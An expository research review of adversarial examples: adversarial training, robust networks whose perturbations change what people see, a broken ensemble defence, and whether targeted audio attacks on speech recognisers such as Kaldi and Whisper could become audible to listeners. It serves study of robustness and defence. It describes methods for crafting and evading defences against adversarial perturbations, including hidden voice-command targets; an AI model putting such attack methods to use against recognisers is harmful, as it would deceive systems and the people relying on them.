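Most robust networks get their robustness from adversarial training, which adds an attack to every training step. If θ stands for the network's weights and L for its loss on a picture x with label y, the aim is

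$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack. For each training picture, the program looks for the perturbation within the budget ε that raises the loss the most. The minimum outside the brackets is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. Given a photograph of a dog, the program might take seven gradient steps to make "dog" as improbable as possible, then adjust the weights so that the network outputs "dog" anyway. It then repeats the process with the adjusted network. The label y stays the same throughout, on the assumption that people would still see a dog.

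Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use an invented classification problem to show what this does. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals it 95% of the time. The other features are weak, each almost pure noise. With 10,000 weak features, for example, each could have a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

An ordinary classifier can average the weak features. The average is centred 0.03 to the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. This is more accurate than the strong feature, so ordinary training favours the weak ones. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label moves the centre to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the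 strong feature. It makes more mistakes on unaltered data, but an attacker has to change the strong feature by more than 1 to flip the classifier's answer.

Real networks show a similar loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust networks are substantially less accurate on unaltered pictures, even when compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the robust networks it covers whose training allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels classify between 82% and 94% of unaltered pictures correctly.

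### Why the target becomes visible

In the invented problem, the weak features are the non-robust ones, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change. Once a network ignores them, the attacker has to make a larger change. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people also ignore small pixel changes, so a network that learns to do the same should rely on features closer to those people use.

They tested this by attacking networks with budgets much larger than those used in training. Perturbations from ordinary networks turned pictures into noisy versions of themselves. With the same budget, perturbations from robust networks often produced pictures that looked like members of another class. Blending the original and the altered picture in varying proportions gave a plausible series from one class to the other, which is what an experiment on the perceptual boundary needs. Tsipras and colleagues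 judged the pictures by eye, though, and called the experiments exploratory. (They credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with a similar observation for digits and letters, using a different way of making networks less sensitive.)

Their argument doesn't rule out that a robust network could rely on large patterns that mean nothing to people. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a reason why this mostly doesn't happen. Natural pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels. Some small changes to a photograph produce another natural-looking picture, but most produce something no camera would record. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes of every kind. The network must still tell the training pictures apart, but for that it only needs to be sensitive to the changes that keep a picture natural, so the penalty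 mainly removes its sensitivity to the others.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that if a network hardly responds to unnatural changes to a photograph, its gradient must point almost entirely along natural ones. Suppose the gradient at some photograph has a length of 3 along the natural directions and 1 along the unnatural ones. Weak random noise then changes the output with a variance proportional to 3² + 1² = 10. The unnatural directions contribute a tenth of that variance, which is also their share of the gradient's squared length. The two shares are always equal for very weak noise. When a network hardly responds to unnatural changes, an attacker who follows its gradient therefore adds things that could occur in a photograph.

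The proof doesn't show that adversarial training produces such a network; the evidence for that is experimental. The experiments measured how well gradients match those of image-generating models, without asking people. Srinivas and colleagues found that more robustness isn't always better, because too much also removes sensitivity that the network needs to recognise objects.

Other ways of making a network robust have a similar effect. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) shows target-like pictures from smoothed networks, which average their answers over many noisy copies of a picture. There, raising the target's score directly seemed to give a better likeness than minimising the usual loss. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) puts the property to practical use by training a classifier adversarially so that its gradients can steer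 an image generator toward a chosen class.

### Nine animals at 200 milliseconds

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran the experiment needed to check the by-eye judgements. (The conference version is titled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.) They used photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 200, and then nine buttons in random positions. They had no time limit for answering. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did not show a pattern after the picture to interrupt participants' processing of it.

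Four versions of the network ResNet50 served as guides for the perturbations. One was ordinary, and the other three came from adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For a targeted perturbation, the program repeats the step

$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_k - \eta\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_k),\,t)\big),$$

where f is the guide network, t the target category and η the step size. Proj shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget ε. If a step takes its L2 norm to 40 and the budget is 30, the program multiplies every value by 0.75. An untargeted perturbation uses the original category in place of t and a plus sign in place of the minus, so that it moves the picture away from that category.

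Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on budgets up to 30, because they estimate that random noise of that size doesn't affect what people see. A picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, which makes 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a norm of 30 changes each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 20 of 255 brightness levels. Two natural photographs typically lie about 130 apart, so the perturbation is less than a quarter of the change needed to swap one photograph for another. In decibels, it is almost 13 dB weaker. Anyone who compares the two pictures can still see such a change, and it is ten times the budget used to train the most effective guide network.

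At a budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from that guide, which was trained with a budget of 3, made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. With targeted perturbations, people named the chosen target 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. After the correction for guessing used earlier, this means people recognised the target in 55% of trials. Perturbations from the ordinary network had no targeted effect and barely reduced how often people named the original category.

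These percentages are corrected for inattention. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, and mistakes on those revealed how often each person clicked at random. Someone who names the target 60% of the time when paying attention, but answers a tenth of the trials at random, would have a raw score of about 55%.

The result held up for other starting pictures, all with a budget of 30:

| Starting picture | People named the target |
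|---|---|
| Photographs from the original collection | 60% |
| Other photographs of the same nine categories | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Noise gives the highest figure, probably because no original object competes with the target. For some categories, though, the results often didn't look convincing. Gaziv and colleagues also steered pictures toward nine animals that the network had no matching category for. For each animal, they averaged the network's internal values over 60 photographs, then altered the picture to bring its values closer to that average. People still named the target well above chance, though less often than before.

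Blending is the visual equivalent of mixing in a second voice. Gaziv and colleagues moved the starting picture toward a photograph of the target category until the change reached the budget. At a budget of 30, this typically covers less than a quarter of the distance between the two photographs, and people named the target no more often than with unaltered pictures. So for images, a perturbation computed from a robust network conveys the target much better than a faint copy of a real example.

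But blending spreads the budget over the whole picture, including the background. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an L2 norm of only 19, apparently on the same scale, so a budget of 30 can be enough to replace a small object outright. The robust network provides a way to find such a change automatically for almost any picture and target.

### How close people come to the network

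The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a robust network. Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison using a second network of the same type, trained separately, because the attack uses the guide network's own gradients, which would make a comparison with that network unfair.

The effect on people depended on how robust the network was. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 1 affected people much less, and those from the network with a budget of 10 were less disruptive for their size than those from the network with a budget of 3. This matches the middle level of robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks also produced much weaker targeted effects than those trained against L2 attacks.

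Time pressure can't explain the result, since viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave largely the same answers for untargeted perturbations. The size of the perturbations alone can't explain it either. Veerabadran and colleagues let ordinary networks change each value in their paired pictures by up to 16 levels, close to the average of 20 here. Those pictures produced only a small bias in a direct comparison. Gaziv and colleagues let people choose the original category, and most still chose the target.

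People in the experiment chose from nine categories, so nobody knows how many would have written "dog" without the list. Some pictures had only two viewers, and the averages are ambiguous. An average of 60%, for example, could mean that each picture convinced six people in ten or that six pictures in ten convinced everyone. Gaziv and colleagues also accept that a target may not be reachable from every starting picture.

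The same method can make the correct category clearer. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust network to alter photographs of animals so that the network's score for the correct animal rose. People recognised the animal more often as the perturbation budget grew. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting didn't help, although they changed the pictures more. This is good evidence that the perturbations contain features of a category, since distortion alone would make recognition harder whichever category's score was raised. In pictures of one moth species, the changes enlarged the distinctive spots on its wings. Beginners trained on pictures altered this way, starting with the easier ones, and were then tested on unaltered pictures. Their accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than a control group's across moths, skin lesions and tissue samples.

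Brain recordings also provide some support. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a network to design subtle image changes that raised the activity of chosen sites in the visual cortex of three macaques. The effects were strong but smaller than the network predicted, much as robust networks overestimate the effect on people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used human brain scans and reports that perturbations from robust networks follow coding directions similar to the brain's, while those from ordinary networks don't. Most of its analyses used perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, which people couldn't detect in a pilot test.

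### When the attack changes the right answer

If perturbations from robust networks change what people see, some of the answers counted as errors when a network is attacked are not errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they built the most robust CIFAR-10 network at the time. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The network still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. The team then examined the 2,629 pictures it misclassified.

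Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled all of these pictures and marked each answer as confident or not. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 28% of those that had fooled the network. For 39% of these, about 280 pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object.

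All three people belonged to the research team, so they knew that someone had altered the pictures to fool a network. They labeled the attacked versions before the originals, so they couldn't have remembered the right answers from them. But three team members are too few for a reliable estimate of how often other people would see the wrong object. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and turning a blurry deer into a blurry horse takes a smaller change than it would in a large photograph. Any wrong answer from the network counted as a success for the attack, so nobody had chosen the horse in advance.

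Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the usual robustness score counts a network as wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label, even if people also see a different object in the altered image.

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's second score is 7,371 correct answers out of 9,273. The human figures assume that people would correctly classify every picture that the network did. On that assumption, even someone who classifies what is actually visible would score only about 90% on the standard test. Bartoldson and colleagues separately predicted from smaller training runs that networks' scores would also level off near 90%, however much computing power went into training them.

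A network could exceed the human ceiling only by giving the original label to pictures in which people no longer see the original object. Preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in adversarial training also create some of these invalid pictures. Training on them teaches the network to ignore changes that people would notice and act on.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

An attack on a robust network finds pictures that the network assigns to the target, and the experimenter then checks whether people agree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), devised a harder test. They look for a picture that one network confidently calls a 3 and another confidently calls a 7. People can't agree with both, so their answers count against at least one of the networks. To find such a picture, a program starts with random pixels and uses gradients to raise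 a score, in its simplest form

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(3 \mid x),\; p_B(7 \mid x)\,\}.$$

The score is the lower of the two networks' probabilities, so it is high only if both are high. If network A gives the 3 a probability of 0.9 but network B gives the 7 only 0.2, the score is 0.2, so the program next alters the image to raise B's probability for the 7.

People could recognise nothing in the digit images made with pairs of ordinary networks. When one network in the pair was robust against L2 attacks, traces of a digit appeared, and people tended to see the robust network's target digit. For small photographs, robust networks predicted people's judgements better than ordinary ones did, but a network that also learns what natural pictures look like predicted them best. No model in either test predicted a person's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

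Pairs of robust networks often produced unrecognisable pictures too, which makes it hard to compare the networks with people. Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a program that generates photograph-like pictures from a list of numbers, and searched over those numbers instead of pixels. They used four networks trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels out of 255, and eight classes such as lion, golden retriever and race car. They kept three pictures for each combination of the 6 pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, which gave 1,008 pictures.

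Sixty people took part, and ten judged each picture. They chose between the two classes that the networks had given it and rated their confidence.

| What predicted a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| One of the two networks used to make the picture | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 60.7% to 73.2% |
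| The majority of the other viewers | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because the two networks behind each picture always give opposite answers. Each choice a person makes therefore agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%, whatever people choose. The individual scores could still have differed. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated viewers that if one network had shared people's judgements, it would have scored about 86% and the others below 50%. All four scored close to 50%, so none stood out as more human-like.

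Even when all ten people classified a picture alike, each network gave the same answer only about half the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority choice of the other viewers matched about 93%. So a program can find pictures that are clear to people but that a robust network confidently misclassifies.

The 17 other networks weren't used to make the pictures, so nothing pushed their scores toward 50%. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network's score on standard robustness tests didn't predict how well it matched people.

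### How both results can hold

In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, most people saw the target in images altered with a robust network. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, robust networks did not predict what people saw. The two results are compatible because changes that make a network more likely to label a dog as a cat can also make the dog look more cat-like to a person, even if the network and the person switch from "dog" to "cat" at different points.

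Suppose a series of altered pictures gradually changes a dog into a cat. The network's label switches to "cat" at a perturbation budget of 10, and people switch at 20, in line with the factor of two. At 30, both label the picture "cat", so the perturbation has worked on people. Between 10 and 20, the network labels it "cat" and people still label it "dog". A program that searches for disagreements will pick its pictures from that range, so the network and people will disagree on all of them.

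Reznik and colleagues point out that their pictures also lie much further from the training data. Adversarial training controls a network's outputs only within a small distance of real photographs, and their search could reach any image that BigGAN can generate. This difference may not completely separate the two experiments, because Gaziv and colleagues' budget of 30 is also far outside the training budget of 3, and they remark that success at that budget was not guaranteed. Following the gradient from a photograph may be a safer way to leave the training range than searching for images that two networks classify differently.

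The studies also used different networks. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained against L-infinity attacks. Networks of this type produced much weaker targeted effects in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues. Nobody has run the disagreement test on the L2-trained ResNet50 that worked best on people.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make almost 20,000 realistic images of digits that either lay on one network's boundary between two answers or were classified differently by two networks. They collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. For close to 80% of the images, at least four out of five answers were one of the two intended digits, although often nearly everyone chose the same one. The networks were therefore a fairly good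 guide to which two digits people might see in an image.

The networks' uncertainty was a poor guide to how ambiguous people found each picture. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08. Further training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74. Apparently a network needs human judgements to learn where people place the boundary between one digit and another, at least for these digits.

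### Readable perturbations without robustness

If attacks on robust networks produce recognisable targets, then readable perturbations might be a sign that a network is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed this hypothesis in *Ensemble everything everywhere* and built a defence around it without adversarial training.

Their network receives each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, with random noise and small random shifts added to each copy. It also takes predictions from several of its layers, because earlier layers often still predict the original object when an attack has changed the final layer's prediction. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking the median or third-highest score for each class instead of the average. An attacker therefore has to change the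 predictions of several layers.

Attacks on this network produced recognisable pictures of the target. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it resisted about 72% of AutoAttack's attempts on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. These figures were comparable to those of the best adversarially trained networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network from the published code and attacked it with methods suited to it. The table shows how many of 100 test pictures the network still classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

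| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 plain gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each picture left 10.9% and 13.6%. The defence had mostly hidden the way to successful perturbations. Its randomness and CrossMax made the loss jump up and down so much that gradient steps got stuck. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average and averaging over the noise smoothed the loss enough for the attack to make progress. (The first version of the evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Fort found it, and the figures above are the corrected ones.)

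Some of the successful perturbations were still readable, including one in which a cat visibly takes on features of a dog, but others showed nothing recognisable. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had readable perturbations but turned out to have little robustness. So robust networks tend to produce readable perturbations, but networks that are easy to fool can produce them too.

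People may recognise the target because of how the program builds the perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that they could get recognisable targets from existing image classifiers, without the defence, by composing the perturbation from layers at several resolutions. A change to the 4-pixel layer alters a large block of the picture, so the program can't rely on fine noise alone and has to draw broad shapes. An attacker who wants people to see the target may therefore not need a robust network, although nobody has yet tested those pictures on viewers as Gaziv and colleagues tested theirs.

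## Whether the image result carries over to sound

It isn't known whether the result of Gaziv and colleagues holds for sound, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a perturbation guided by a robust speech or hearing network made listeners hear a chosen phrase. The nearest evidence comes from adversarially trained word-recognition networks and from attacks that researchers forced to be loud or speech-like.

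### Word networks with a simulated ear

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) trained networks to name the word in the middle of a two-second recording, out of 793 possible words. A fixed program first turns the recording into a cochleagram, a picture of the sound modelled on the inner ear. The program splits the sound into 211 frequency bands between 50 Hz and 10 kHz, measures the strength of each band 200 times a second, and raises each value to the power 0.3, so a sound with ten times the amplitude only doubles the value. The cochleagram then goes into a ResNet50, the architecture that Gaziv and colleagues used for pictures.

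One of these networks had adversarial training. For each training recording, the program took five gradient steps to find a harmful perturbation that changed no sample by more than 0.001. The recordings had a root-mean-square level of 0.1, and a perturbation within the limit can't exceed 0.001 on the same measure. The signal-to-noise ratio was therefore at least

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.1}{0.001} = 40\text{ dB}.$$

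Adversarial training took about 114 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 18 for ordinary training.

Another network had random noise added to every cochleagram instead. Its robustness rose with the noise up to a point and then fell, because strong noise also hides the differences between words. Under attack, the network with the best noise level was only slightly less accurate than the adversarially trained one, and both were more accurate than the ordinary network. All the attacks were untargeted, and Dapello and colleagues didn't play the perturbed recordings to listeners. Their study shows that robust word networks are possible, but not what a large targeted perturbation made using one would sound like.

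### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues later did play sounds computed from such networks to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they made "model metamers", sounds that a network treats as practically identical to a natural recording but that may sound completely different to people.

Metamers exist because each stage of a network can discard information. For example, a stage that only adds two numbers outputs 8 for the inputs 3 and 5, and also for 6 and 2. Later stages receive 8 in both cases and can't recover which pair produced it.

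To make a metamer, the program runs a natural recording through the network and stores the activations A at one chosen stage. It then starts from white noise, computes the noise's activations A′ at the same stage, and uses gradient descent to adjust the noise until

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

is as small as possible. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 4.5), the value is 0.5/5, or 0.1. The program takes 24,000 steps and halves the largest allowed step every 3,000. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the recording's far better than those of random pairs of recordings, and if the network gave both the same word.

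The experiments tested two types of word-recognition network, with 20 listeners per experiment. The sounds came from 400 speech clips, each with a different word in the middle. Listeners typed part of the word they heard and completed it from a list of 793, so a guess would be right about once in 800 tries. The task is close to free transcription of a single word.

People recognised metamers from the early stages well, but these closely resembled the original recordings. Recognition dropped sharply for metamers from later stages, many of which sounded like noise, though the networks still assigned them the right word. A metamer can thus put an ordinary word network in almost exactly the state that a clear recording of "million" produces, while a person hears nothing like "million".

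Adversarial training made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues perturbed either the waveform or the cochleagram during training. With waveform perturbations, people recognised the metamers better than those of the ordinary network in four of five comparisons. With cochleagram perturbations, the improvement was larger and appeared in both types of network. Random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect, so simply training on noisy input can't explain it. But many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable.

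This is the best evidence that the image result might carry over, because robust training moved computed sounds toward words that people recognise. But the experiment differed from a targeted attack. The program imitated a recording of the word by matching its activations, whereas an attack such as Carlini and Wagner's has only text. That difference matters less at the last stage, where little more than the word scores has to match. The program also started from noise, which contained no other message, and could change it without limit. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures that started from noise are the closest visual equivalent, and people named the target in 70% of them.

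Poor sound metamers don't rule out a successful attack on listeners, because people also had trouble recognising image metamers. Feather and colleagues made visual metamers too, including some from a ResNet50 trained with an L2 budget of 3, the same architecture and budget as Gaziv and colleagues' most effective guide. People didn't fully recognise the metamers from that network's late stages, although a network of that kind can be used to change what people see in a photograph. A metamer has to reproduce every activation at a stage, starting from noise, while a targeted attack only has to raise the score of one category.

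### Removing what people can't hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, tried to make a recogniser more human-like by limiting its input. Their program, named after the French word for a tamer, removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. It then divides the recording into small cells of time and frequency and computes the masking threshold for each. A cell stays only if

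$$S > H + \Phi,$$

where S is its level, H the threshold and Φ a safety margin, all in decibels. If the threshold is 45 dB, a cell at 50 dB stays when Φ is 0 but disappears when Φ is 6. The recogniser, a version of Kaldi, trains on what is left.

Ordinary Kaldi uses sound that people can't hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave it filtered speech, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. The retrained version with both filters had an error rate of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so the inaudible parts made little difference to it.

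The team then attacked the recogniser with full knowledge of the filter. They tried to make it transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, for the quietest successful perturbation of each recording.

| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
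| Ordinary Kaldi, plain attack | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 | |

The paper's headline figure, a 24.33 dB increase in the perturbation, comes from comparing the second row with the fifth, so it depends on only two successful recordings. The rise at Φ = 6 is smaller but much better supported. The strictest filter also raised the error rate on ordinary speech to 7.83%.

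In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of altered speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. Each set contained the original, a deliberately bad version, an attack on ordinary Kaldi and attacks on three filtered recognisers. Ratings differed strongly between the versions, and for speech the version alone explained most of the variation. The attacks on the filtered recognisers sounded clearly worse to listeners.

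Nobody asked the listeners which words they heard, so the test can't show whether "send secret financial report" had become audible or the noise had just become louder. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the ultimate goal is the perceptual boundary between the two messages, and suggest that an attack should eventually need changes so large that people hear the target message. They call their work a step in that direction and leave the rest to future research.

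Filtering alone may not make listeners hear the target message. The filter determines which cells reach the recogniser, but not how the recogniser interprets them. If Kaldi classifies some audible pattern of hiss as an "s" followed by an "e", an attacker can use that pattern, and listeners will hear hiss. Adversarial training penalises the recogniser for depending on such patterns, at least if a small perturbation can create them.

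### Changes that sound like speech

Another way to keep a perturbation from being mere noise is to let a speech synthesiser produce the whole recording. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, use WavLM, a network that turns speech into a list of numbers for each short frame, and a vocoder, a second network that turns those numbers back into sound. They add the perturbation to the numbers in between:

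$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x)+\delta),$$

where E is WavLM and V the vocoder. The L2 norm of δ may be at most 10% of the norm of E(x). The program takes 50 steps to make the correct text as improbable as possible for a small version of Whisper, with a penalty for abrupt changes between frames and for excess energy above 6,000 Hz.

The attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. Ten volunteers who transcribed the attacked recordings had an error rate of only 5.47%. When they heard both versions, they also judged 86% of the attacked clips indistinguishable from the original. So people still heard the original words, even though the changes came from a speech-generating program.

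The attack was untargeted, so there was no particular phrase for the volunteers to hear. Its budget was also chosen to preserve quality, and larger budgets made the recordings score much worse on automatic measures of quality. How a targeted attack with a large budget would sound is an open question. A vocoder makes a speech-like result more likely, but it also brings back the trivial answer. With enough freedom, the program could change the numbers until they matched those of a recording of the target, and the vocoder would then produce the target as ordinary speech.

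The phonetic study by Dar and colleagues used target messages ranging from "yes" and "open the door" to sentences designed to contain many different sounds. But it measured the strength of the perturbations and the change in the speaker's voice, and neither measure shows which words people would hear.

### The image budget in decibels

Gaziv and colleagues' most striking results used an L2 budget of 30. Comparing this with speech attacks requires converting it to a signal-to-noise ratio.

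Two unrelated photographs typically lie about 130 apart. If they have equal contrast and nothing in common, the squares of their contrasts add, so the distance is √2 times the contrast of either one. (Contrast here means the L2 norm of the picture after subtracting its average brightness.) This gives

$$\text{contrast} \approx \frac{130}{\sqrt 2} \approx 92, \qquad \text{SNR} \approx 20\log_{10}\frac{92}{30} \approx 9.7\text{ dB}.$$

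The same calculation for the budget used to train the guide network, which was 3, gives about 30 dB.

| Perturbation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Pictures in which most people named the target | about 10 dB |
| Adversarial training of the picture network | about 30 dB |
| Adversarial training by Dapello and colleagues | at least 40 dB |
| Speech attack in *TransferBreaker* | 27 dB |
| Live speech attack by Xie and colleagues | 20 dB |

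The successful picture perturbations had about 50 times the power, relative to the original, of those in *TransferBreaker* and about 11 times that of those by Xie and colleagues. The perturbations by Xie and colleagues still raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec2 model from about 2% to 35.6%. The usual speech attack is therefore far too weak for a fair comparison with the pictures, and its use of an ordinary network as a guide is a separate problem.

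The training budgets differ too. The sound limit in the table allows at most a tenth of the relative power that the picture limit allows. Feather and colleagues also trained some networks with a waveform L2 budget of 1. If their recordings had the same level and length as those of Dapello and colleagues, this budget corresponds to 26 dB, which is closer to the picture network's budget.

A decibel of picture noise isn't perceptually equal to a decibel of sound. But random noise with a norm of 30 leaves a photograph recognisable, and steady noise at 10 dB leaves speech easy to understand for people with normal hearing. A large effect on perception at either budget would therefore have to come from the pattern of the perturbation.

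However, listeners can already understand much of a real voice at this level. In Thomas and colleagues' study, they identified half the keywords spoken by a man whose voice was 11.5 dB weaker than another man's. A copy of the target mixed in 10 dB below the original audio would be slightly louder than that. Blending a photograph with a picture of the target had no such effect at a budget of 30. A quieter voice can be heard during the pauses and weak spots in louder speech, while a faint photograph laid over another is mostly hidden.

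Success therefore requires more in sound than in pictures, where it was impressive that people could see the target at all. Adversarial examples for a robust speech network would have to convey the target at a lower level than a voice can, or stop people from hearing the original. Scoring each transcript against both the original and the target would distinguish these outcomes.

### Why a sentence is harder than a category

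A picture of a dog can be made to look like a cat in many ways, such as by changing the ears or the fur, because a viewer needs only enough cues to choose "cat". There are far fewer ways to make a recording sound like a particular sentence, because the sounds have to come in the right order and last for a plausible time.

"Send secret financial report" has about 24 phonemes. If a listener had a 90% chance of catching each one independently, they would catch all 24 only 8% of the time. People fill in missing sounds, so they would understand the whole phrase more often than that, but a perturbation that gets most of the sounds right may still leave the listener with fragments.

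At a normal pace of roughly 0.12 seconds per phoneme, the phrase takes about 2.9 seconds, so it fits into a five-second recording. But the attack's objective doesn't require that pace. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried targets with between 1 and 20 phonemes per second. The perturbations had to be stronger as the rate rose to about 12, and beyond that their strength levelled off. An attack can likewise make DeepSpeech output text far faster than anyone could say it. The attacker would have to add natural timing as a separate requirement.

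The original sentence also makes the target harder to hear. To silence a sound completely, a perturbation must contain an inverted copy with the same energy. At 10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the original's energy. If the attacker used all of it for an inverted copy of the whole sentence, the amplitude would fall by 32%, and the sentence would be 3.3 dB quieter. Covering the sentence with noise would take far more energy than the attacker is allowed.

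The attacker can instead concentrate the energy in one part of the recording. Replacing a piece of speech with an unrelated piece of equal strength takes about twice the energy of that piece. If the power is constant, a tenth of the sentence's energy is therefore enough to replace 5% of the sentence, or 0.15 seconds of a three-second recording. That is long enough to turn "pill" into "bill", though an audio editor could make the same change without any network.

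Longer targets would have to reuse many of the sounds in the original recording. The collections of misheard words show that this is possible for some words, as when listeners heard "clinic" as "finish". It is harder to see which sounds "okay google browse to evil dot com" could reuse from "without the dataset the article is useless", so a fair test should include targets at several phonetic distances from the original.

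Another difficulty is that the recogniser may print words that the audio only weakly supports. Kaldi combines the output of its acoustic network with a language model, which estimates how probable each sequence of words is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the acoustic network scores "rapport" 0.4 and "report" 0.3 for how well they fit the sound, while the language model gives "rapport" a probability of 0.0001 after "financial" and "report" 0.02. Multiplying the two gives 0.00004 for "rapport" and 0.006 for "report", so Kaldi prints "report" although "rapport" fits the sound better. Whisper has no separate language model, but it predicts each token partly from the tokens before it, which has a similar effect.

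Once the recogniser has accepted "send secret financial", it needs less acoustic evidence for the last word, and an attacker who minimises the perturbation will take advantage of this. People use context too, and a listener who heard those first three words might also fill in the fourth. But listeners who hear the sentence about the dataset have that sentence as context, which makes them more likely to keep hearing the original. In a successful attack, the recogniser's context is the target words it has already accepted.

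### Choosing a guide

A word network avoids the language-model problem because it has to identify each word from the sound alone. Among existing networks, those that Feather and colleagues trained with cochleagram perturbations seem the best place to start, because people recognised more of the metamers made from them. One could take recordings with a clear word in the middle, perturb each toward several other words at signal-to-noise ratios from 30 down to 5 dB, and have listeners choose from a list that includes the original word. For comparison, listeners could also hear perturbations made with an ordinary network and recordings with a real voice mixed in at the same level. This would be close to Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, with spoken words in place of animals.

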